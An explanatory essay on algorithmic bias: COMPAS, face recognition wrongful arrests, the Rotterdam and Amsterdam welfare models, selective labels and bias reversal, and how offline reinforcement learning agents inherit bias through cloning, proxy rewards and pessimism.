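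Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data set, which many later studies of fairness use. The base rates are therefore less certain than the exact counts suggest. Chouldechova's identity doesn't depend on them, because it holds for any score and any population. The dispute never settled whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants when measured by the crimes people actually commit.

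### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

With face recognition, at least, testers usually know who is in each photograph, so they can check whether a program matched it correctly.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that drew most attention to the subject, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two standard collections of faces, IJB-A and Adience, were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so a company that checked its program against them could easily overlook errors on darker faces. These error rates are for programs of that time and do not measure how often a program confuses one person with another.

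In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most face recognition algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. These algorithms give each pair of photographs a similarity score and report a match if the score passes a threshold, which is normally the same for everyone. They can fail to match two photographs of the same person or wrongly match photographs of two different people.

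NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces missed matches and false matches to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting, for example, can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because the program gives pairs of strangers higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. This can happen when the training data contain too few faces from a group.

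The differences can still be very large. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which one algorithm searched a database of about 350,000 people for faces that were not in it. Its false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

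NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The database included 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches mostly occur within a group and rise in proportion to its size, a rough correction lowers the first ratio to about 60 and raises the second to about 50. So the make-up of the database explains little of the disparity. These ratios are for one algorithm, though, and others do much better or worse. In a presentation, NIST charts one developer's "broad durable gains" between 2017 and 2026 in avoiding missed matches, and warns that users may keep running old versions.

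A false match can put someone in jail only if an officer acts on it. NIST describes police searches with no similarity threshold, in which the program returns the most similar faces in the database and a person judges them. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every face the program returns is wrong. The search can therefore provide only a lead, so officers need other evidence before they make an arrest.

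Officers have sometimes failed to check evidence they already had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false face recognition match. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. Any face recognition program will sometimes rank a stranger too highly, as this one did, but the officers were wrong to arrest someone whom the footage ruled out.

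As of March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after face recognition errors had been documented in the United States. This count leaves out arrests that nobody has traced to the software. Without the number of searches for each group, it also does not show whether the risk is higher for Black suspects, or whether better training data would have prevented any of the arrests. Better data might well have helped, because a program that overestimates the similarity between strangers in one group gives officers more convincing wrong candidates from that group.

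Rite Aid's use of face recognition provides better evidence that error rates differ between groups in practice. The American pharmacy chain used the technology to look for alleged shoplifters. Staff confronted customers after false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

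### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. Few outsiders have had such access to a government's risk-scoring system.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It ranked every recipient, and each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked. Some investigations involved only documents, but in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Even small errors could lead the city to cut or stop someone's benefits.

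The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). Each was labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", although "fraud" included honest mistakes. This is a case of selective labels, because the city learned whether people had broken a rule only if it investigated them. About half of the people in the training data were labelled "fraud", compared with about 21% of those the city investigated at random.

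The way the city chose people for investigation could itself have taught the model a false pattern. Some were chosen at random, some after anonymous tips, and some because the city was looking into a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose that 20% of both men and women break a rule, but that investigators find a violation in 60% of the cases that start with a tip. If 80 of 100 women in the data came from tips and 20 from the random sample, 52 of them have the "fraud" label. If the proportions are reversed for men, only 28 do. A model trained on these records would rate women as nearly twice as risky, although the two groups behave identically. (The numbers are invented. Lighthouse Reports did not know which groups this kind of selection affected.)

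The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have contained about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input by a wide margin, and the model gave younger people higher scores.

To measure how each trait affected the scores, Lighthouse Reports copied the data, changed the trait for everyone and ran the model again. With every other input unchanged, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to receive a high-risk score. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several traits together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be above the cut-off as someone with the opposite characteristics.

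These tests show that the model itself penalised the traits, which a simple comparison of groups could not show. Parents, for example, were almost 1.7 times over-represented among high scores, but making everyone a parent of one child raised that group's share by only 9%, so most of the penalty came from other inputs associated with being a parent.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the "fraud" labels, so it could not establish how often the model was wrong about each group. A group could have scored higher because it broke the rules more often. That seems a weak defence of how the model scored people with poor Dutch, since the city later agreed that the model's language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. By the city's own evaluation, the model was also only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud.

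Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model singled out particular groups, but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city paused the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had criticised the model because people could not find out whether it had flagged them and because some inputs could bias the results. Rotterdam said its own later checks also found bias, which it could not remove despite changing the inputs four times.

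### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

Amsterdam wanted to avoid what had happened in Rotterdam and elsewhere. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications and pick out those that deserved an investigation. The model used only 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. Officials still made every decision. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a check by one employee, an investigation by another and a final decision by a third.

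Amsterdam's training data had some of the same weaknesses as Rotterdam's. The data came from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

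Amsterdam then chose to define fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group, so that no group would bear a disproportionate share of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports had the city run tests on its real data and calculated the share wrongly flagged, along with three other measures, for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
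| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the last. This is the same conflict between measures as in the COMPAS dispute. The figures imply that the city's staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data to be worth investigating, and with base rates that far apart, the measures could hardly agree.

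The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. When the city checked its caseworkers' decisions, it found the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, so the model doesn't seem to have learned its bias from their prejudice. The past investigations may have contained another bias, or the mix of people in them may have skewed the model, but the evidence isn't enough to tell which.

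To correct the model, the city gave non-Western people's past cases less weight in training if they had been worth investigating and more if they had not. It did the reverse for Western people. On the earlier applications, the two groups now had almost the same share of wrong flags. But they differed more than before in what proportion of their flags were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

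Unequal base rates make it impossible to close all the gaps at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the first of these trade-offs by calling it mathematically guaranteed.

In mid-2023 Amsterdam piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

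The model flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new weights suited an earlier set of applications and may not have suited those of 2023. Chance may also have played a part, because there were so few applications.

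The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about another year to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very difficult to justify a system with such bias. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

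### How the faults differ

In the courts and in both Dutch cities, the people who made the records had chosen whom to arrest or investigate. An auditor would check for bias using data shaped by the same choices, so a model could reproduce the bias and still pass the audit. Developers of face recognition have a simpler problem because they know which photographs show the same person. They can collect more faces from a group that the program confuses and measure whether its errors fall.

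More records of the usual kind would not have helped Rotterdam much, since they would have come from the same tips and targeted investigations. The city could instead have trained and tested the model on the people it had investigated at random. With a larger random sample, it could have estimated how often each group actually broke the rules, but this would have meant investigating more people who had given no cause for suspicion. In Amsterdam, the first model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, so using it in place of the caseworkers would have changed which groups bore more of the mistakes. In the pilot, the corrected model wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, as the caseworkers had.

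The harm is easier to trace in some cases than in others. The people wrongfully arrested are known, although both the software and officers' carelessness contributed to their arrests. Rotterdam investigated people its model selected, but nobody outside the city could count how many of these investigations were needless in each group. The missing evidence on COMPAS includes how judges used the scores and how many crimes the police never connected to anyone.

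## Does biased data always produce biased decisions?

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that under certain conditions, the more prejudiced the people who made a set of records were against a group, the more favourably a model trained on those records treats that group. This effect, which they call bias reversal, is the opposite of "bias in, bias out", a common summary of the danger in records like Rotterdam's. The proof concerns a simplified decision-maker, so its practical importance depends on how closely real decision-makers match it.

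### How prejudice can make a group look safer

Rambachan and Roth's main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search for contraband. Suppose that half of the people in a group carry contraband with probability 5% and half with probability 25%. The officer can tell the two halves apart by how people behave, but writes down nothing that distinguishes them. (The numbers are invented.)

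An officer who searches anyone with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband searches only the second half, and 25% of the searches find something. A second officer is prejudiced against the group and thinks a 5% chance is enough. This officer searches everyone, and 15% of the searches find something.

A model trained to predict the result of a search has to give everyone in the group the same score, because nothing in the records separates the two halves. The score is 25% if the model was trained on the first officer's records and 15% if it was trained on the prejudiced officer's. If the police search everyone who scores 20% or more, they will search the whole group using the first model and nobody in it using the second.

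The lower score is also correct, since 15% is the group's true rate. The first officer's records overstated that rate because the officer had used information the model didn't have to pick out the most likely carriers. The prejudiced officer was less selective, so that officer's records didn't overstate the rate.

The result needs three conditions:

- Selective labels: the records contain an outcome only for people the officer searched.
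- A taste for discrimination: the officer acts as if searching a member of the group brought an extra payoff.
- Unrecorded information: the officer knows something relevant that the data omit.

In the proof, a find is worth 1 to the officer, a search costs c, and τ is the extra payoff from searching a member of the group. The officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least c − τ. In the example c is 0.20, and τ is 0 for the first officer and 0.15 for the second. The model's score for people with the same recorded traits is then:

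score = μ + E[U | U ≥ c − τ − μ]

Here μ is the true rate among these people, and U is the officer's estimate of an individual's risk minus μ. The second term is the average of U among the people searched. As τ rises, the officer searches people with lower values of U, so the average falls, which lowers the score. If the officer knows nothing beyond what is in the records, U is zero for everyone and the officer's prejudice has no effect on the score.

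The theorem only compares models trained on different sets of records. A model trained on a prejudiced officer's searches may still be unfair to the group, but it will be no harsher than one trained on an unprejudiced officer's.

### Two ways to inherit the bias

Rambachan and Roth describe two changes to the training that make "bias in, bias out" true again. A developer can train the model to copy the officer's decision instead of predicting the outcome. They describe copying human decisions in this way as common in hiring. Or a developer can keep the outcome but count everyone the officer didn't search as innocent. Developers of some medical models similarly count untested patients as healthy.

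| What the model predicts | Score from the first officer's records | Score from the prejudiced officer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 25% | 15% |
| A search, among everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting the unsearched as innocent | 12.5% | 15% |

In the first row, prejudice affects only which people are in the training data. In the other two, it changes the label itself.

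The theorem also assumes that officers record outcomes honestly. If the prejudiced officer planted contraband on about 12% of the innocent people searched, the records would show 25% again and the reversal would disappear. Labels can also be wrong without anyone lying, as happened when health spending was used as a measure of health need.

Another assumption is that the model uses race as an input. Leaving race out makes no difference if the other inputs reveal it completely. If they reveal it only partly, the effect can favor either group. For example, the recorded traits of the extra Black pedestrians whom a prejudiced officer searches might be more common among white people. These pedestrians' low rate of contraband would then mostly lower the scores of white people. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

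### The stop-and-frisk simulation

To illustrate the theorem, Rambachan and Roth used records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the stops of Black and white pedestrians that ended in a search, so they knew every outcome. They then hid some outcomes to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice.

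They first estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband from recorded traits, such as age, build and location, and from the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then treated everyone whose estimate fell below a cut-off as not searched, and varied the gap between the cut-offs for Black and white people. The final models could not use the stated reasons, so these stood in for information that officers have but don't record. Half of the people always counted as searched, but the share of them who were Black ranged from 80% to 95%.

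As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on outcomes placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population. The model that copied searches and the model that counted people who had not been searched as innocent both placed more Black people there.

The simulation shows that the theorem can hold with ordinary models and a limited amount of messy data. It does not show that New York's officers met the three conditions, because Rambachan and Roth built those conditions into it. Part of the shift probably came from the white pedestrians. With the total number of searches fixed, more searches of Black people meant a higher cut-off for white people, which would have made the white people in the training data look riskier.

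### When prejudice leaves fewer records

A prejudiced officer creates extra records about a group, while a prejudiced employer or lender creates fewer, but the reversal occurs in both cases. Suppose half of a group's applicants have a 50% chance of succeeding in a job, half have an 80% chance, and only the hiring manager can tell them apart. If the manager hires anyone with at least a 50% chance, 65% of the hires will succeed. If a prejudiced manager requires an 80% chance from this group, 80% of the hires will succeed, and a model trained on those hires will predict an 80% success rate for the whole group.

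This time the reversal makes the model less accurate, because the true rate is 65%. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, found that the more prejudiced the earlier manager was, the more unqualified people the outcome-trained model hires, and the less profit the firm makes. If hiring every applicant would lose money, then beyond a certain level of prejudice the firm earns more from a model that copies the manager's decisions. At the extreme, the copying model hires nobody and breaks even, while the outcome-trained model hires everybody at a loss.

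A firm with no prejudice could therefore have a financial reason to choose the model that discriminates. But Jin compares only two models, and neither corrects for the missing outcomes. A firm that corrected for them might not have to choose between higher profit and less discrimination.

### What the missing outcomes hide

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists more examples from medical testing, child welfare, credit, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

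*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) connects the problem to work that economists began in the 1970s and 1980s, and describes two ways to handle it. One is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that people with the same recorded traits would have the same outcomes on average whether or not they were selected. This assumption fails for the first officer's records. It assigns a 25% rate to the unsearched half of the group, whose true rate is 5%.

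The other approach is to calculate the range of possible answers without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. The first officer searched half the group and found contraband on 25% of them. The rate in the other half could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the rate for the whole group lies between 12.5% and 62.5%. A range this wide is of little use for comparing groups. Still, Liu and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes find a rule that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups than the existing one and has no larger gap in decision rates.

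Many standard corrections give extra weight to the selected people who most resemble the unselected. These corrections depend on the assumption that every kind of person has some chance of being selected. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, consider this assumption rarely reasonable, because outcomes are never recorded for people whom experts find easy to rule out.

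Selective labels can also make a fairness check meaningless. Suppose an auditor tests a lender for equal opportunity, using only applicants known to be creditworthy because they repaid a loan from that lender. All of them were approved, so the approval rate is 100% in every group and the gap between groups is always zero.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, showed the consequences in a lending simulation. They trained four existing kinds of reinforcement learning agent, three of which were designed to limit unfairness. All four left a true gap of 30 to 41 percentage points, because the measured gap was zero and the fairness-aware agents therefore had nothing to correct. A new agent that predicted the missing outcomes, and approved more uncertain applicants to improve its predictions, cut the gap to 3 points. It also made less money, turning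 a starting fund of 1,000 into about 1,246, while each of the other four finished with more than 1,620.

### Evidence from real decisions

Amsterdam's first welfare model may be a case of bias reversal, since its mistakes affected non-Dutch applicants more, while caseworkers' mistakes affected Dutch applicants more. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found problems, and the model would have learned to rate Dutch applicants as lower risk. The published figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

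Better evidence comes from New York's bail courts, which assign cases to judges roughly at random. Some judges release far more defendants than others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used these differences to estimate how much misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest, there would be if a judge released everyone.

They then trained a model only on released defendants, without race as an input. When the model recommended release as often as the city's judges granted it, it recommended release for white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An auditor with data only on released defendants would have measured a gap 1.2 points smaller.

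In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) tested a simpler model and then corrected it for the missing outcomes. The correction reduced the model's squared error by about 12.5% but left the racial gap in scores almost unchanged. Black defendants scored 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct before the correction, and 2.7 points higher after it. The gap came from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk.

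Arnold and colleagues did not compare models trained on data from more and less prejudiced judges, so this is only an indirect test of bias reversal. But if judges had released only the safest Black defendants, the uncorrected model should have been more lenient toward Black defendants than the corrected one. It was very slightly more lenient, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Any reversal was too small to outweigh the bias in the inputs.

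Hiring data show what can happen when the third condition is missing. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied how a Fortune 500 firm chose applicants for first interviews. They trained a model on the outcomes of past interviews to predict which applicants the firm would hire. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of those the firm's screeners chose, but only 4.2% of those the model chose.

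The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and strict screeners' picks did no better afterwards than lenient screeners' picks. This suggests that screeners had little useful information beyond the résumé, in which case the theorem predicts no reversal. The label, whether an applicant was hired, may also have been biased because it depends on another human decision.

Li and colleagues also tested a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which each decision stands alone. It gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so the firm would learn more about them. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those it chose rose to 24.3%. By one estimate, the firm would eventually hire 27% of the applicants the bandit chose, compared with 32% for the other model and 10% for the human screeners. The bandit more than doubled the minority share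 while the other model more than halved it, even though both started from the same firm's records and learned from outcomes.

### From predictions to agents

Rambachan and Roth studied prediction models, so applying their result to agents that choose actions is an inference. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded decisions without using reward, so it should reproduce any bias in them. An agent that copied the first officer's decisions would search half of the group, and one that copied the prejudiced officer's would search all of it.

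An agent that learns from outcomes could do the opposite. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for finding contraband and loses 0.20 for each search. In the first officer's records, the average reward for searching someone in the group is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, so the agent would search everyone in the group. In the prejudiced officer's records, the average is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the agent would search nobody in the group.

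This reversal depends on the same conditions as before. If the officers had no unrecorded information, the agent would learn the group's true rate from either officer's records, and it would learn neither the prejudice nor its reverse. If the prejudiced officer planted evidence, the agent would learn that searching the group is rewarded and would inherit the bias. When prejudice has left very few records of an action, such as hiring people from a certain group, the result also depends on how the agent estimates the value of actions it has rarely seen.

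## How does a reinforcement learning agent absorb bias from recorded data?

An agent that learns offline usually works from records with four parts: a person's state s, the action a that the behaviour policy took, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the long-run worth Q(s, a) from such records, computes a target for each one:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

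The max is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by reducing the average squared difference between its estimates and the targets (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). After training, the policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

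Suppose a patient reports a pain level of 6, gets a recorded call that earns a reward of 1, and reports a 4 the next week. If the agent currently values the best action at level 4 at 3, and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.)

Bias can enter the policy because the update rule uses the recorded reward r, state s and next state s′ as if they were correct, and because the data contain no evidence about actions that nobody recorded. The simplest way for bias to enter does not involve the target.

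### Copied decisions

Behaviour cloning usually maximises the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded decisions, where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The formula contains no reward, so training fits the policy to good and discriminatory decisions alike.

Removing race from the data does not prevent a model from learning racial bias. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) took real clinical notes, removed references to race, and added simulated treatment decisions that were racially biased. Models trained on this data still made biased recommendations. They predicted only a single decision, but an agent that clones recorded behavior learns each decision in a longer sequence in the same way. The bias in the study was simulated, but the paper cites evidence of real bias, including a finding that Black patients in emergency departments are about 30% less likely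 than white patients to get painkillers for acute pain.

Faithfully copying recorded decisions can help reveal differences in how groups were treated. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) trains policies on the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and compares these policies with clinicians' real decisions to look for groups that received different care.

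### A reward that measures the wrong thing

A proxy label enters the agent's learning target as the reward, r. Suppose a health system rewards an agent for saving money, and a $1,900 course of nurse visits cuts the cost of a patient's other care by 20%. Without the visits, that care would cost $10,000 for one patient and $8,200 for another who is equally sick but belongs to a group with poorer access to care. (Obermeyer and colleagues found about the same difference between Black and white patients with the same number of illnesses.) The reward for the visits is $100 for the first patient and −$260 for the second, so the agent sends a nurse only to the first.

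An error in the reward r also affects the value estimates for earlier decisions, because the Q inside the target is an estimate of later rewards. If r is too low by 0.1 at every step, Q ends up too low by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1.0 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the recorded reward r is too low by the same amount for every action, the actions keep their order and the policy need not change. The error does harm when its size depends on the action, for instance when patients in one group under-report how much a live call helped them but report accurately after a recording. More records of the same kind would only make the agent more certain of the wrong value.

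### State variables that reveal a deleted attribute

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the records leaves its effects in the state s, the next state s′ and the reward r, so the learned policy may still discriminate, as Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel point out in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023).

The problem is harder in sequential decisions. Wang and colleagues note that a sensitive attribute affects the current state both directly and through earlier states and decisions. One pain report may reveal little about a patient's group, but an agent that uses the whole history could infer it from weeks of reports and responses to calls.

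Deleting the attribute can even cause harm. Suppose patients in group 2 under-report pain, so a reported level of 4 means a 4 in group 1 but a 6 in group 2. Among patients who report a 4, a live call is worth 0.2 less than a recording in group 1 and 0.4 more in group 2. If three quarters of the records at this level come from group 1, the average difference is 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.05, so an agent without the attribute gives all of these patients a recording. With it, the agent would give the group 2 patients live calls, provided the reward captured their real improvement.

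The records may also omit something that affected the decisions. Suppose half of each group is severely ill. Treatment is worth 0.80 for mild cases and 0.40 for severe ones, while no treatment is worth 0.70 and 0.30. On average, treatment is worth 0.60 and no treatment 0.50. But if doctors treat group B only when the illness is severe, and don't record the severity, the treated patients in group B average 0.40 and the untreated ones 0.70. The agent would estimate that treatment harms group B. If the doctors had treated only group B's mild cases, the agent would have overestimated the benefit of treatment, an error similar to bias reversal.

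Frauen and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. Wang and colleagues explain that this assumption holds automatically for PowERED, because the algorithm that chose the calls used only recorded information. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold for records of decisions by doctors or loan officers.

### Thin coverage and pessimism

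The max in the target is unreliable when some actions have few or no records. If nobody took an action in a given state, no record corrects its Q-value there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the max may select such an action only because its random initial value was high.

A few lucky records can mislead the agent in a similar way. If a treatment works 40% of the time, there is about a 3% chance that it will work for at least 15 of 25 patients, and practically no chance that it will work for at least 240 of 400. The more treatments the agent compares, the more likely it is to choose one that did well only by chance.

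Pessimism is the usual remedy. In the version that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the agent subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), which is larger the less certain the agent is about the action:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Γ(s, a)

This protects people from untested actions, but it can also deny a group a treatment that works. Suppose treatment is again worth 0.60 and no treatment 0.50 in both groups, and the agent has estimated all four values correctly. The penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of records. There is only one decision, so later rewards don't matter.

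| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records of treated patients | 400 | 25 |
| Treatment: estimate minus penalty | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Records of untreated patients | 400 | 400 |
| No treatment: estimate minus penalty | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Agent's choice | Treat | Don't treat |

Suppose an agent trained on hospital records treats group A but not group B, although both would benefit equally. The records and the reward are accurate. Doctors may have treated few people in group B because of prejudice, or because the hospital opened its clinic far from where they live. The agent would behave the same way in either case.

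If the data included 45 treated patients from group B instead of 25, the agent would treat the group. But adding more records of untreated patients would worsen the bias. With 10,000 of them, no treatment would score 0.49 for group B, and the agent would need 83 treated patients to choose treatment. A data set can therefore include many people from a group but too little evidence about the action they need.

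*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a pessimistic algorithm makes about the best possible use of its records, even if they don't cover every action. But the guarantee is weaker where the best action has fewer records, so the inequality remains. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if the penalised scores never exceed the true values, the agent's loss is at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. In the example, that limit is 0.05 for group A and 0.20 for group B.

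A serious argument for accepting this is that pessimism in medicine limits decisions to treatments backed by scientific evidence, as *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) argues. Twenty-five patients provide little evidence, and a treatment that helps one group might harm another. Still, pessimism is a choice, and *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) discusses a result that it is only one of many equally good approaches by one natural worst-case standard.

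The agent could also pool the two groups. With 425 treated patients, treatment would score 0.55, and the agent would treat everyone. That decision is right if the treatment works equally well in both groups, as it does here, but pooling misled the agent about the pain reports. A neural network pools to some extent anyway, since it makes similar estimates for patients with similar records, so the gap in a deep learning system could be smaller than in the table.

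Other offline methods penalise the policy for departing from the behaviour policy. Wu and colleagues choose the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + λ log π_β(a | s)

where π_β(a | s) is the behaviour policy's probability of taking the action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, doctors treated half of group A but only about 6% of group B. With λ at 0.05, treatment scores 0.57 for group A and no treatment 0.47. For group B, treatment scores 0.46 and no treatment 0.50, so the agent again treats only group A.

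This penalty makes the agent partly copy the doctors again, and a larger data set does not remove it. If the hospital had ten times as many records of every kind, the 1/√n penalty would allow treatment for group B, because treatment would score 0.54 against 0.48. But doctors would still have treated about 6% of the group, so the penalty for departing from their decisions would be the same.

### Learning the same behaviour from the wrong reward

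If pessimism is strong enough, the choice of reward may hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on standard data sets with false rewards. They set every reward to zero, replaced each one with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed its sign so that good behaviour earned the least.

They trained about 16,000 agents with several algorithms. In some tasks, the agent had to move a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker or "half-cheetah" forward. In 15 others, it had to use a robot arm to do something like open a door or insert a peg. The table gives scores for ATAC, one of the pessimistic algorithms, on three of the data sets. Random movement scores about 0, and an expert scores about 100.

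| Training data | Recorded behaviour | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, an agent trained with the negated reward, which penalised what it should have been seeking, did twice as well as the robot in the recorded data and slightly better than an agent trained with the true reward. Some results with the robot arm were similar. On the peg task, behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with the negated reward 92%.

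The bias comes from which situations were recorded. In the hopper data, a run ends when the robot falls, so good runs are longer than bad ones. A pessimistic agent gives low values to situations missing from the data, including anything after a fall. It therefore learns to stay upright and keep moving much as the recorded robot did in its longest runs, regardless of the reward it is given.

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward while almost never reaching a combination of state and action that is absent from the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". If the reward is zero everywhere, the agent has only this constraint to follow. The constraint applies to the whole future, so an agent may avoid an action with many records because it leads to a situation with few.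 For example, a hospital's agent might stop referring group B patients to a specialist because the records contain few treatments for them after the referral.

The effect fails for the half-cheetah, where all recorded runs have the same length and the data include both poor and expert running. Staying within the data doesn't help the agent distinguish good running from bad, so it needs an accurate reward.

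Results also varied by algorithm. CQL, another popular method, scored 81.4 on one walker data set with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. Li and colleagues also gave the agents trained on false rewards some help. For each data set and reward, they chose the best of up to four settings by measuring real performance, which a developer with only false rewards could not do. They also removed the records of falls when training the hopper and walker on false rewards.

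Li and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, offline agents may pick up racial or gender bias from their data, and that developers can't easily correct it by relabelling the records with a different reward. They did not test this, and their experiments used benchmark control tasks rather than data about people.

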